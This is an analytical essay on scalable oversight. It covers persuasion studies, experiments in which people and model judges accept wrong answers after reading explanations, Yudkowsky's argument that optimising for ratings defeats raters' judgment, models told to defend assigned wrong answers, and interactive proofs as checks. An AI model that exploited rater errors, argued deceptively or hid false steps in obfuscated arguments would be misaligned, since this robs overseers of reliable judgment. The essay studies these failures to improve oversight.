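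Weak arguments from a committed arguer can count against the claim. In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a listener's belief should start at 50 percent, rise with each point the arguer makes, and drop when the arguer says "Therefore," because the listener then knows that there are no more points. Another commenter added that belief should end up higher if the case was better than one would expect from such an arguer if the evidence were evenly balanced, and lower if it was worse. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes a similar argument with a statistical model in which each argument is a random draw and the listener knows that someone has censored the draws. An argument that would have lowered the listener's estimate without the censoring can then raise it.

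An overseer can learn less from how much a language model says in favor of an option than from how much a human says. The model can write equally long arguments for any option and rarely seems to run out of points, so the overseer has to judge the quality of the points instead.

### Stories that fit the facts

An arguer can also mislead an audience without hiding anything, by interpreting facts the audience already has. The economists Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) worked out the limits of this tactic in *Using Models to Persuade*. In their theory, a "model" is an account of how past data bear on the question, not an AI system. The persuader cannot change the data but can propose a model. The receiver adopts whichever available model makes the data most likely.

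Their main example is an investor considering an entrepreneur's sixth startup. The first two failed and the next three succeeded. The investor initially assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, and that the same rate applies to all the startups. If the second assumption is correct, the predicted chance that the sixth startup succeeds is 57 percent.

The entrepreneur proposes that something changed after the second failure, so only the three successes matter, which raises the prediction to 80 percent. This story also fits the record better than the correct model does. It gives this exact sequence of results a probability of 8.3 percent, five times the correct model's 1.7 percent. An investor who chooses the explanation that fits the data best will therefore adopt the false one.

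The investor mistakenly ignores that the entrepreneur saw the results before choosing among four places to put the change. If the investor treats the four as equally likely, the idea that there was some change fits the data only about 2.3 times as well as the idea that there was none. An investor who initially gave a change one chance in ten should then raise that to about one in five, and should not accept the entrepreneur's story.

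Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that receivers can judge a story but can't invent a rival one, have no prior opinion about which stories are likely, and don't discount a story because its author is biased. They report that their main results broadly hold when receivers are more skeptical of biased persuaders or average over several stories. Their receivers are not completely gullible, because they reject any story that fits the data worse than the one they already have. *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a later theoretical paper, supports this part of the theory by citing experiments by Ambuehl and Thysen in which people were remarkably good at discarding models that contradicted the data.

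The need to fit the data also limits how far a persuader can shift the receiver's beliefs, because a story that makes the data look unsurprising gives the receiver little reason to change them. Nobody can persuade a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James because he made one free throw. The throw could be a sign of such rare talent only if ordinary players almost always missed, and the fan knows that they don't.

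More data may not help the receiver. A longer record of startups gives a persuader more points at which to claim that something changed, and the true model explains a record poorly when much of it is due to chance. In these cases the receiver often finds a false story more convincing than the true one, even after hearing both. Competition between persuaders doesn't reliably fix this, because each proposes a story that fits the data too closely, and the receiver learns little from the data.

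An overseer reading about A, B, C and D is in a similar position. The page for A has to be consistent with the question and with whatever chemistry the overseer remembers. A chemist knows hundreds of facts that the page could contradict, so they would catch most false derivations. Someone with school chemistry knows only a handful, and the model can write an explanation that fits those facts for nearly any option.

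### Arguing for contradictory conclusions

Tor Økland Barstad, who writes about AI alignment, has proposed a way to test how much "wiggle room" a method of argument has, meaning how much freedom it leaves to argue convincingly for opposite claims. He imagines AI systems that build arguments out of small pieces, and a scoring rule that rates each argument, mainly by predicting whether careful human reviewers would agree with the pieces. A system argues as well as it can for a claim, and then as well as it can for the opposite claim. If both arguments get high scores, a high score is no reason to believe either claim. The test needs a system that tries equally hard on both sides, and Barstad leaves open how to ensure that.

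Suppose we test a method on many pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false in each pair. The percentage of true claims it accepts and the percentage of false claims it accepts can add up to at most 100 percent plus the share of pairs in which it accepts both. If it accepts both claims in 2 percent of pairs and accepts 95 percent of true claims, it can accept at most 7 percent of false ones, so its likelihood ratio is at least 13. But the test can't distinguish this method from one that accepts 95 percent of false claims and 7 percent of true ones, because both could produce the same result.

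A method therefore has to pass the test before anyone should trust it, but passing isn't enough. Suppose an overseer wrongly believes that a sequence of reactions always yields the most stable compound available, and that this compound is B. Each time someone runs the test, the page for B will succeed and the pages for A, C and D will fail, so the answer will be wrong without any contradiction to reveal it.

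Barstad recognizes that if AI systems also help to design the scoring rule, one of them could write a rule that gives high scores only to arguments for the conclusion it favors. He suggests keeping such rules short, building them only from approved parts, and excluding questions to reviewers about the conclusion itself. These restrictions make it harder to bias a rule deliberately, but they don't remove a mistake that all the reviewers share.

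### Searching for whatever the rater likes

So far the false-acceptance rate has been a fixed number. Yudkowsky argued in a comment on Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), a post about having AI systems argue against each other, that it will rise as systems get better at finding what people approve of. He imagined a system, the "High-Rated Sentence Producer," whose operators rate each sentence it writes from 1 to 100. To isolate the problem, he assumed that the system has no hidden goals and never tries to seize control of the ratings. His argument runs roughly as follows:

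1. The system searches for the sentences that its operators will rate highest.
2. A rating is an imperfect measure of what the operators want, such as truth or usefulness, so they overrate some sentences.
3. A search for high ratings favors sentences that deserve them, and also sentences that the operators overrate.
4. The wider the search, the more likely it is to reach sentences that the operators overrate badly.
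5. People's ability to reject bad arguments developed against persuasion by other people, so it is probably only strong enough for persuaders of about that strength.
6. The system is useful because its sentences get higher ratings than a person's would, which implies that it searches harder than a person does.
7. A hard enough search will therefore find sentences that get high ratings because they defeat the operators' judgment.

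The third step can be expressed mathematically. Let V be the true value of a sentence, D the rater's error, and U = V + D the rating. Suppose V and D are independent and follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions) with mean 0 and variance 1. A sentence with a rating of 3 then has an expected value of 1.5 and an expected error of 1.5. If the variance of D is 10 instead, a sentence with a rating of 11 has an expected value of 1 and an expected error of 10. In both cases, we should expect the highest-rated sentences to be better than average, but not as good as their ratings.

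In this version, searching harder still helps. Yudkowsky's fourth step works only if the raters' errors are larger for some kinds of sentence than for others. Suppose the error has variance 1 for 99 percent of sentences and variance 10 for the remaining 1 percent. Nearly all the sentences rated 3 are of the ordinary kind, and their average value is about 1.5. About 87 percent of the sentences rated 6 are of the error-prone kind, and the average value is only 0.9, so a search that raises the rating from 3 to 6 makes the result worse on average.

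Yudkowsky's own example is an early search engine that looked for omelet recipes by counting the word "omelet." This worked as long as people weren't writing web pages to exploit the count. The correlation between the count and recipes failed once spammers filled sales pages with the word to attract visitors.

The second and third steps are hard to deny. The fifth is a conjecture about evolution that no measurement supports, and the sixth overlooks that a system can earn higher ratings honestly by knowing more than a person. The conclusion also doesn't specify how hard a search has to be before it does this damage, so an overseer can't use it to judge whether present models search that hard.

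Ngo accepted the argument and replied that it was one reason to value debate, which might let people reliably judge more complex arguments. He expected debate to eventually fail too, but hoped, without much confidence, that it would first help find a better method. Another commenter, Ofer, considered the suggestion that a system could simply search no harder than a person would. He doubted that this is easier, because performing at a human level while staying aligned may be a much narrower target than getting top ratings by breaking the operator.

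A commenter called William_S replied that he would not expect this kind of failure if the system could produce only single steps of a mathematical proof and people judged each step without seeing the earlier ones. People's error in judging a small step is small for every step the system could write, so a wider search would not find one that they misjudge badly. Many small steps can still add up to a proof of something difficult. He thought it was worth trying to split other arguments in the same way, but hard to know whether this is possible. Researchers have since studied this question in experiments on long arguments.

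### Experiments on persuasion

Some evidence supports the argument from selection. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training language models on human approval made people more likely to accept the models' wrong answers.

In a larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. In one experiment, a mild version of Yudkowsky's search, the researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, generated at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points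 to the persuasive effect of open models. The effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, similar to that of a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive instruction to give a model was to supply facts and evidence. This shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

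In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford nevertheless calls the results good news, because the models persuaded people with evidence and argument rather than psychological tricks. He also notes that inaccuracy did not correlate with persuasive effect, and that telling a model to persuade regardless of the truth did not make it more persuasive. False claims may therefore be a side effect of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. This should not reassure an overseer much, because if participants had been good at noticing false claims, the less accurate conversations should have persuaded them less.

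The follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 8.2 points further than ordinary participants did. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

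These results support part of Yudkowsky's sixth step, since models now out-persuade even very persuasive people, at least in text. They don't show that the models exploit a flaw in human judgment that people can't. The AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero.

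Neither study can supply the two rates in the formula, because there is no answer key for political positions, and a ten-point shift may be towards the truth or away from it. A length limit might remove much of a model's persuasive advantage, but it would also leave less room to explain the right answers.

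## What happens when people and models read explanations of wrong answers

Exam problems have answer keys, so experimenters can count how often readers accept right and wrong answers. Some experiments use a model's ordinary mistakes, which are what most overseers face. In others, experimenters tell a model to defend a wrong answer they have picked, which is closer to what overseers face when someone wants to deceive them.

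### Exam problems that a model got wrong

Palod and colleagues came closest to testing the overseer who knows only school chemistry. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the advanced entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants saw R1's answer to each problem and judged whether it was correct. They earned $3 for taking part and 25 cents for each correct judgment.

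Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the question and the answer, another also saw R1's full trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace instead. A fourth group read a one-sided justification by DeepSeek V3, which was instructed to explain why the answer was correct. The last group read V3's reasons why the answer might be correct, then its reasons why it might be incorrect. The table gives the acceptance rates and the discrimination calculated from them.

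| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Answer and one-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

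In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call traces and justifications "persuasive but not informative" and conclude that only the two-sided form helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own figures do not fit this conclusion well. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers, so its readers told right from wrong as well as readers of the two-sided form did. Even the one-sided justification raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by only about 4.

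Palod and colleagues also measured "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3 percent, in the group that saw no explanation, and between 40.9 and 43.9 percent in the other groups. Yet they write in their introduction that traces and justifications increased false trust.

The two-sided explanation reduced false acceptances the most. People who read it accepted wrong answers at a rate 7 percentage points lower than people who saw only the answer. The summary lowered the rate by 3 points, and the trace hardly changed it. This difference would matter to an overseer who loses more by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one.

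The sample is too small to be sure of any of this. Each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. The 7-point drop in false acceptances could easily be chance (p = 0.156). An experiment would need roughly 730 judgments of wrong answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. However, readers of the one-sided justification accepted significantly more wrong answers than readers of the two-sided form (p = 0.017).

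Palod and colleagues also report that the two-sided form made judgments more accurate overall than the answer alone (p = 0.032), but their simpler comparison of the two accuracy rates gives a 95 percent interval from −2.6 to 17 points, which includes zero. They did not test the trace against the answer alone. If we treat the judgments as independent, the trace's 15-point gain in discrimination has a margin of error of about 19 points. The explanations probably helped these readers somewhat, but we can't tell from this experiment which kind helped most.

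Readers' sense of being helped was a poor indicator of whether the answer was right. After each problem, participants reported whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published percentages imply that readers of the one-sided justification said yes for 84 of 100 right answers and 82 of 100 wrong ones, while readers of the trace said yes for 62 and 51. Readers still relied on this feeling, accepting 87 percent of the answers whose traces they found helpful but only 36 percent of the others.

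In a larger study, people who saw the AI's full reasoning trace scored lowest. Fernandes, Kosch and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much*, gave 569 people ten logic questions in the style of the US law school admission test, along with an AI assistant that got five of the ten right. People who saw only the assistant's answers scored 6.19 on average, those who also saw a summary of its reasoning scored 6.08, and those who saw the full trace scored 5.45.

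The full-trace group also used a smaller model, which the experimenters had matched to the other one for the number of questions it got right, and people in that group had to press a button to see the model's final answer. Either difference could have lowered the scores. The test score combines people's own skill at logic with their ability to judge the assistant, so it does not give the two acceptance rates.

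Fernandes and colleagues also asked people how many questions they thought they had got right. All three groups guessed too high on average, by 1.74 questions with the answer alone, 2.37 with the summary and 3.16 with the full trace. The last two averages are doubtful because their standard deviations are above 6 questions, which is impossible if every guess was between 0 and 10. The data probably include entry errors. The results are preliminary, and a fuller analysis may resolve this.

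### When people know that the model is usually right

Half of the answers in both experiments were wrong, but the models people consult are usually right more often. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore used answers that were right 75 percent of the time and told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. The two-option questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language.

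In the first study, 192 people answered four questions on their own, discussed each one with an early version of ChatGPT, and then answered again. The discussion raised their accuracy from 55 to 71 percent, still below the 75 percent they would have reached by always accepting the model's usual answer. Participants did resist wrong answers a little. An average participant who started out 50 percent confident in the model's answer would have ended up about 82 percent confident if it was right and about 69 percent confident if it was wrong.

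Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations after which people answered correctly even though the model's usual answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer this time. In 40, people found a contradiction in the model's replies, used information in them to work out the answer, or both. Looking for contradictions may stop working with models whose replies are more consistent, whether or not those replies are true.

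The second study gave people web access and much more time. Its 106 freelancers, each paid at least $840, worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and its argument, then spent about 20 minutes on research. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list made no significant difference to final accuracy, which was 73 percent with it and 74 percent without it. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggested research questions were likely to be useful.

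After the research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favor evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even if the claim had little to do with the error.

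Another possible explanation is that the easily available web pages are misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so people might have reached the wrong answers even without seeing GPT-4's. Testing this would require seeing how people do on the same questions without GPT-4's answers. Ten people did work without them, and they were right 73 percent of the time overall, about as often as the 106 people who saw them. Two of the ten scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than anyone in the larger group. But ten people are too few to settle the matter, and their overall score doesn't show how they did on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

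Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On the factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People may have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't. This sensible strategy doesn't require them to judge an explanation, and it helps less as models become able to correctly answer nearly every question that their users can.

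### When the reader is another model

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, both in tests and in training. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 of these judge models on questions about images, including medical scans and charts. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions, 84 correctly. The judges saw the image, the question and the answer, with or without an explanation, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct.

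On average, the judges accepted 76.7 percent of right answers and 57.6 percent of wrong ones without an explanation. With a plain justification, they accepted 87.4 percent of right answers and 70.3 percent of wrong ones. The gap between the two rates therefore narrowed slightly, from 19.1 to 17.1 points, while the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by almost 13 points. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so most of the change would not be visible from accuracy alone.

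Cai and colleagues separated the judges' willingness to accept an answer from their ability to tell right from wrong. They used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception. It treats a judge as giving each answer a score for how correct it seems, and accepting every answer above some threshold. The scores of right answers follow one bell curve and the scores of wrong answers another. The distance between the centers of the curves, d′, measures how well the judge tells them apart, and the criterion measures how high the threshold is:

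d′ = z(true-acceptance rate) − z(false-acceptance rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(true-acceptance rate) + z(false-acceptance rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A lower criterion means the judge accepts more of both the correct and the wrong answers. With a plain justification, the criterion fell by 0.39 on average, a clear shift towards acceptance. The average d′ hardly changed, and the small increase could be chance. d′ can rise slightly while discrimination in percentage points falls slightly, because a rate that is already high has less room to increase.

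Applying the same formulas to the exam experiment's table, I get a d′ of 0.16 for people who saw only the answer and between 0.39 and 0.57 for people who also read an explanation. The trace and the one-sided justification also lowered the criterion by about 0.2, but the two-sided form left it almost unchanged. Palod and colleagues were therefore right that some explanations made people more willing to accept any answer, but the same explanations also seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which the model judges on average failed to do.

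The judges responded to the content of the explanations. When Cai and colleagues replaced the explanation with vague text that could accompany any answer, the judges accepted slightly fewer answers. When the explanation belonged to a different question, the judges rejected many more answers, and their rejection rate for right answers rose by 31 percentage points. But when given a relevant, plausible explanation, a judge accepted between 36 and 39 percent of the wrong answers it had previously called definitely incorrect, compared with 10 percent when given the vague text.

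Cai and colleagues generated arguments with 41 persuasion techniques, including threats and dense factual detail. These arguments raised false acceptances by 12.5 points, about as much as a plain justification did. The techniques that sounded most rhetorical worked no better than the others, so screening explanations for manipulative language would have given these judges little protection.

Some models differed greatly from the average. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when it saw a plain justification, and its discrimination rose from 5.5 to 21.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which initially had the best discrimination, also improved slightly. But Luna became more likely to accept wrong answers on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, so its improvement may not be general. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the question before grading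 the answer, reduced false acceptances on average but did not help every model.

### Explanations of assigned wrong answers

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani and colleagues (2024) gave models a question and a wrong answer and asked for an explanation. The explanations made the wrong answers more convincing to both people and model judges. The models' tactics included rewording the question, sounding more confident and selecting favorable evidence, as one would expect of the clever arguer in Yudkowsky's essay.

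Cai and colleagues ran a similar test with 70 easy questions. They had GPT-5.4 mini give a deliberately wrong answer to each question and argue for it. The judges could answer 93 percent of the questions correctly by themselves, and this knowledge protected them considerably but not completely. They accepted 16 percent of the wrong answers without an argument and 23 percent with one. GPT-5.4 mini was also one of the judges. It answered 98.5 percent of the questions correctly when asked directly, but arguments still raised its false-acceptance rate by 7 percentage points.

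The most detailed evidence on people comes from *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 589 Americans rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labeled each statement true or false, sometimes incorrectly, and participants could revise their ratings. Some saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation. GPT-3, an older model, wrote the explanations by completing sentences such as "This is FALSE because…".

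An incorrect label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, or more than 40 percent each, so most of the combined effect came from the label. People who did well on a test of resisting their first intuition were not significantly better protected. Participants learned only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive, so people who expect deception might respond differently.

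Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only 1 point after an honest explanation, but can move down by 3 after a deceptive one. The result doesn't show that people who began undecided would find a false explanation more convincing than a true one.

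Logically invalid explanations were less credible. An explanation is logically valid in this sense if its reasons, assuming they were true, would support the label. Suppose a false headline says that a town has banned bicycles. "The town banned every vehicle without an engine" would be a valid explanation, although it is untrue. A reader who knows nothing about the town can still notice that "Many cyclists live in the town" wouldn't support the headline even if it were true.

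This is some evidence that people check what they can. Such checking would not protect an overseer from a competent deceiver, who can reason correctly from a false premise.

### Reasons for and against the same answer

If a one-sided explanation makes people too willing to accept an answer, showing them the case against that answer as well might help. Si and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, where 80 people checked factual claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or search results. People were about equally accurate with both, and faster with the explanations, but they relied on the explanations too much when these were wrong. Explaining both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this over-reliance, but did not significantly outperform search results.

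The later experiments suggest the same conclusion. In the exam experiment, readers of the two-sided form accepted the fewest wrong answers. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, half of the participants read arguments for both options before they talked to the model. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other half and were more often right when it was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. Their overall accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the other half, but it did not improve significantly more after they talked to the model.

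The case against an answer also makes people doubt right answers. In the exam experiment, readers accepted 67.7 percent of right answers with the two-sided form and 74.0 percent with the one-sided justification. The better choice therefore depends on how often the model is right. If readers accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates with a more accurate model, the one-sided justification would lead to more correct judgments once the model was right more than about 64 percent of the time. At 90 percent, readers would judge 71 percent of answers correctly with the one-sided form and 66 percent with the two-sided one, while accepting every answer unread would be correct 90 percent of the time.

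Explanations can also make people's confidence less accurate. In Recchia and colleagues' study, people who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities than people who did not. The researchers think this is because those who hadn't read both mostly trusted the model, which was right three times out of four.

The method's success must also depend on the quality of the objections. Palod and colleagues print an example where R1 solved an integral correctly. V3's case against the answer lists slips that somebody could make, such as forgetting to divide by two, but doesn't show that R1 made any of them. A careful reader can learn a lot from the objections if they are usually this vague for right answers but identify a real mistake in wrong ones. But V3's objections to a wrong answer will also be vague if it can't find the mistake. Palod and colleagues didn't examine how often V3's objections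 were vague or identified a real mistake. In their experiment, one model wrote both sides, whereas in debate each side has a model trying to win.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to verify

Studies have seldom found that explanations help a person with an AI adviser do better than the person or the AI would alone. In *In search of verifiability* (2024), Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that this is because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. On their theory, describing how the system reached the answer doesn't help unless it also makes the answer easier to check. They add that for many tasks, no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

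Finding a way through a maze is harder than following a route that someone has drawn. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people look for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI system. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check. They helped less when checking took as much effort as solving the maze.

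The theory fits part of the exam experiment. Before seeing each answer, participants reported whether they could solve the problem. When they thought they might solve it given time, they judged 61 percent of answers correctly with the one-sided justification and 47 percent with the answer alone. When they said they could not solve it, the figures were 51 and 47 percent. Fok and Weld would predict this if participants could follow some of the steps in the first case but not in the second.

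Other results from the same experiment fit less well. The summary raised accuracy from 47 to 57 percent among people who could not solve the problem, but only from 47 to 52 percent among people who thought they might be able to. The full trace also raised accuracy to 59 percent among those who could not solve it. They may have noticed signs of trouble, such as the model repeatedly changing its approach, without checking the mathematics. But the groups are small, and these differences could also be due to chance.

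Sources can also make an answer easier to check, because they let the reader compare it with something the model did not write. According to Palod and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

But people and models can be misled even when they are able to verify an answer. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study could use the web and had 20 minutes per question, and many were offered a bonus for being right, but they still became more confident in wrong answers. The model judges were given the image containing the evidence. On the questions about photographs, Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, which should have made checking easier. Judges accepted 27 percent of wrong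 answers with no explanation, 42.5 percent with a justification, and 49.7 percent with a justification and the box.

These results don't contradict Fok and Weld, who claim only that explanations can't help unless they make verification easier. A reader still has to check the answer and look for anything that would show it is wrong. The red box directed the judges to the object the answer named, even when the right answer was a different object. A route drawn through a maze is more useful because a wrong route has to cross a wall somewhere, and anyone who follows it will see where.

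Explanations between people can work better than most of these experiments suggest. In *Explanations* (2024), the economists Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Constantin Schesch had people record spoken explanations of their answers to financial questions. Other people either saw only a speaker's answer or also heard the explanation. Hearing the explanations made listeners considerably more accurate because it helped right answers spread more than wrong ones, though it did not stop wrong answers from spreading.

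One reason was that explanations of right answers contained richer arguments. A person who has misunderstood compound interest can often say little to support the wrong answer, so a thin explanation is a sign that the answer may be wrong. Readers got no such sign from V3's justifications, which they found about equally helpful for right and wrong answers.

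## Checks that limit how often a false claim can pass

In the exam experiment, readers accepted between 47 and 58 percent of the wrong answers, and nobody could have calculated that rate in advance. For some claims, an overseer can calculate a limit on the false-acceptance rate before hearing any argument, and the limit holds no matter who argues for the claim. The Miller–Rabin test gives such a limit for claims that a number is prime. Computer scientists study such checks as interactive proofs.

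Suppose a color-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The friend can answer correctly every time if the colors differ, but has to guess if the balls are identical, and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. The friend doesn't need to explain what red looks like, and she couldn't check such an explanation.

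Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. As *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes them, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier, which has limited time and uses random numbers to choose its questions. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement with high probability. Soundness means that no prover can convince it of a false one, except with a small probability. The formal definition in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) is roughly that, for every false statement x and every prover P,

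Pr(the verifier accepts x after its exchange with P) ≤ δ

The probability that a false claim passes comes from the verifier's random choices, so the overseer doesn't need to know how honest or skilled the prover is. An experiment can't establish a limit like this. The 58 percent rate at which wrong answers got past readers of the one-sided justifications was an average over four wrong answers and the text DeepSeek V3 wrote for them, and a more persuasive writer might have raised it.

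Weak verifiers can check surprisingly hard claims this way. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomically long time. One such problem is deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position in Hex, on a board of any size. Some proof systems have a weaker guarantee that holds only against provers with realistic computing power.

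*How to Avoid Debate* applies interactive proofs to AI oversight, as an alternative to having two models argue against each other. Zhang and colleagues treat a task as a computation that occasionally requires a person's judgment, and they explain that the verifier needs only a few of these judgments to catch a wrong claim. Because the judgments define what counts as correct, the method can't catch mistakes in them.

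### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two matrices, A and B, we combine each row of A with each column of B, which takes about two billion additions and multiplications if both have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Suppose a model supplies a matrix C and claims that AB = C. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check this without doing the whole multiplication:

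1. Toss a coin for each of 1,000 entries to get a random column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r, and reject the claim if Cr differs from A(Br).

If C is correct, the two columns always match. Each round takes about six million operations, so ten rounds take about 3 percent of the work of multiplying A by B.

A round can miss an error, as a small example shows. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the model's answer, C, has 51 as the last entry. If r is (0, 1), then A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), which exposes the error. If r is (1, 1), the results are (41, 93) and (41, 94), which also exposes it. If r is (1, 0) or (0, 0), the check multiplies the wrong entry by zero and C passes, so only two of the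 four possible columns expose the error.

For matrices of any size, at least half of the possible choices of r expose an error in C. If C is wrong in row j and column k, imagine that coin tosses have already set every entry of r except the kth. Changing the kth entry from 0 to 1 changes the gap between A(Br) and Cr in row j by the size of the error, which is not zero. The gap can therefore be zero for at most one of the two values, so the last coin toss exposes the error with a probability of at least one half.

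A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and ten rounds with probability at most 1/1,024. A correct product always passes, so the likelihood ratio after ten passes is at least 1,024. An overseer who initially gave C a 10 percent chance of being right should then be more than 99 percent sure of it. A written explanation of how the model calculated C would not change these figures.

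The model has to commit to C before the overseer tosses the coins. Suppose the matrices are 20 by 20 and the model knows in advance which ten columns the overseer will use. To pass with a wrong C, it needs a row of 20 errors that cancel out for each of those ten columns. Ten equations of this kind in 20 unknowns always have a nonzero solution, so the model can always find a wrong C that passes. The Miller–Rabin test failed for the same reason when the author chose the bases.

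### Errors that show up in only one place

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with ten sessions, which must meet 100 requirements. Each session must suit its speakers and room, which accounts for ten of them. The other 90 are that no two sessions need the same speaker or room at once. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, one of these requirements fails, and anyone who compares the two entries will see the conflict.

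Suppose this is the only fault and an organizer checks some of the 100 requirements, chosen at random. Ten checks miss the fault 90 percent of the time, and 50 checks miss it half the time. The organizer has to check 99 requirements to cut the chance of missing it to 1 percent. If each requirement is drawn at random without keeping track of repeats, reaching 1 percent takes 459 checks.

Both methods replace one large check with small, easy ones, but they differ in how many of those checks would reveal an error. At least half of all possible columns r would reveal one wrong entry in C, while only one requirement would reveal Lee's double booking.

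Recalculating a random sample of C's entries would be as weak as spot-checking the schedule. For 20-by-20 matrices, five rounds of Freivalds' check take 11,700 operations, enough to recalculate 300 of the 400 entries in C. Recalculating 300 random entries would miss a single wrong entry with probability 1/4, while five rounds of Freivalds' check would miss it with probability at most 1/32.

A false claim can pass even if the model splits its argument into parts that an overseer can check. If one step in a 100-step derivation is false, an overseer who reads ten random steps will probably miss it, and a dishonest author needs only one false step to reach a false conclusion. Reading every step would solve this only if the overseer could recognize the false one, and in an obfuscated argument nobody available can locate the error.

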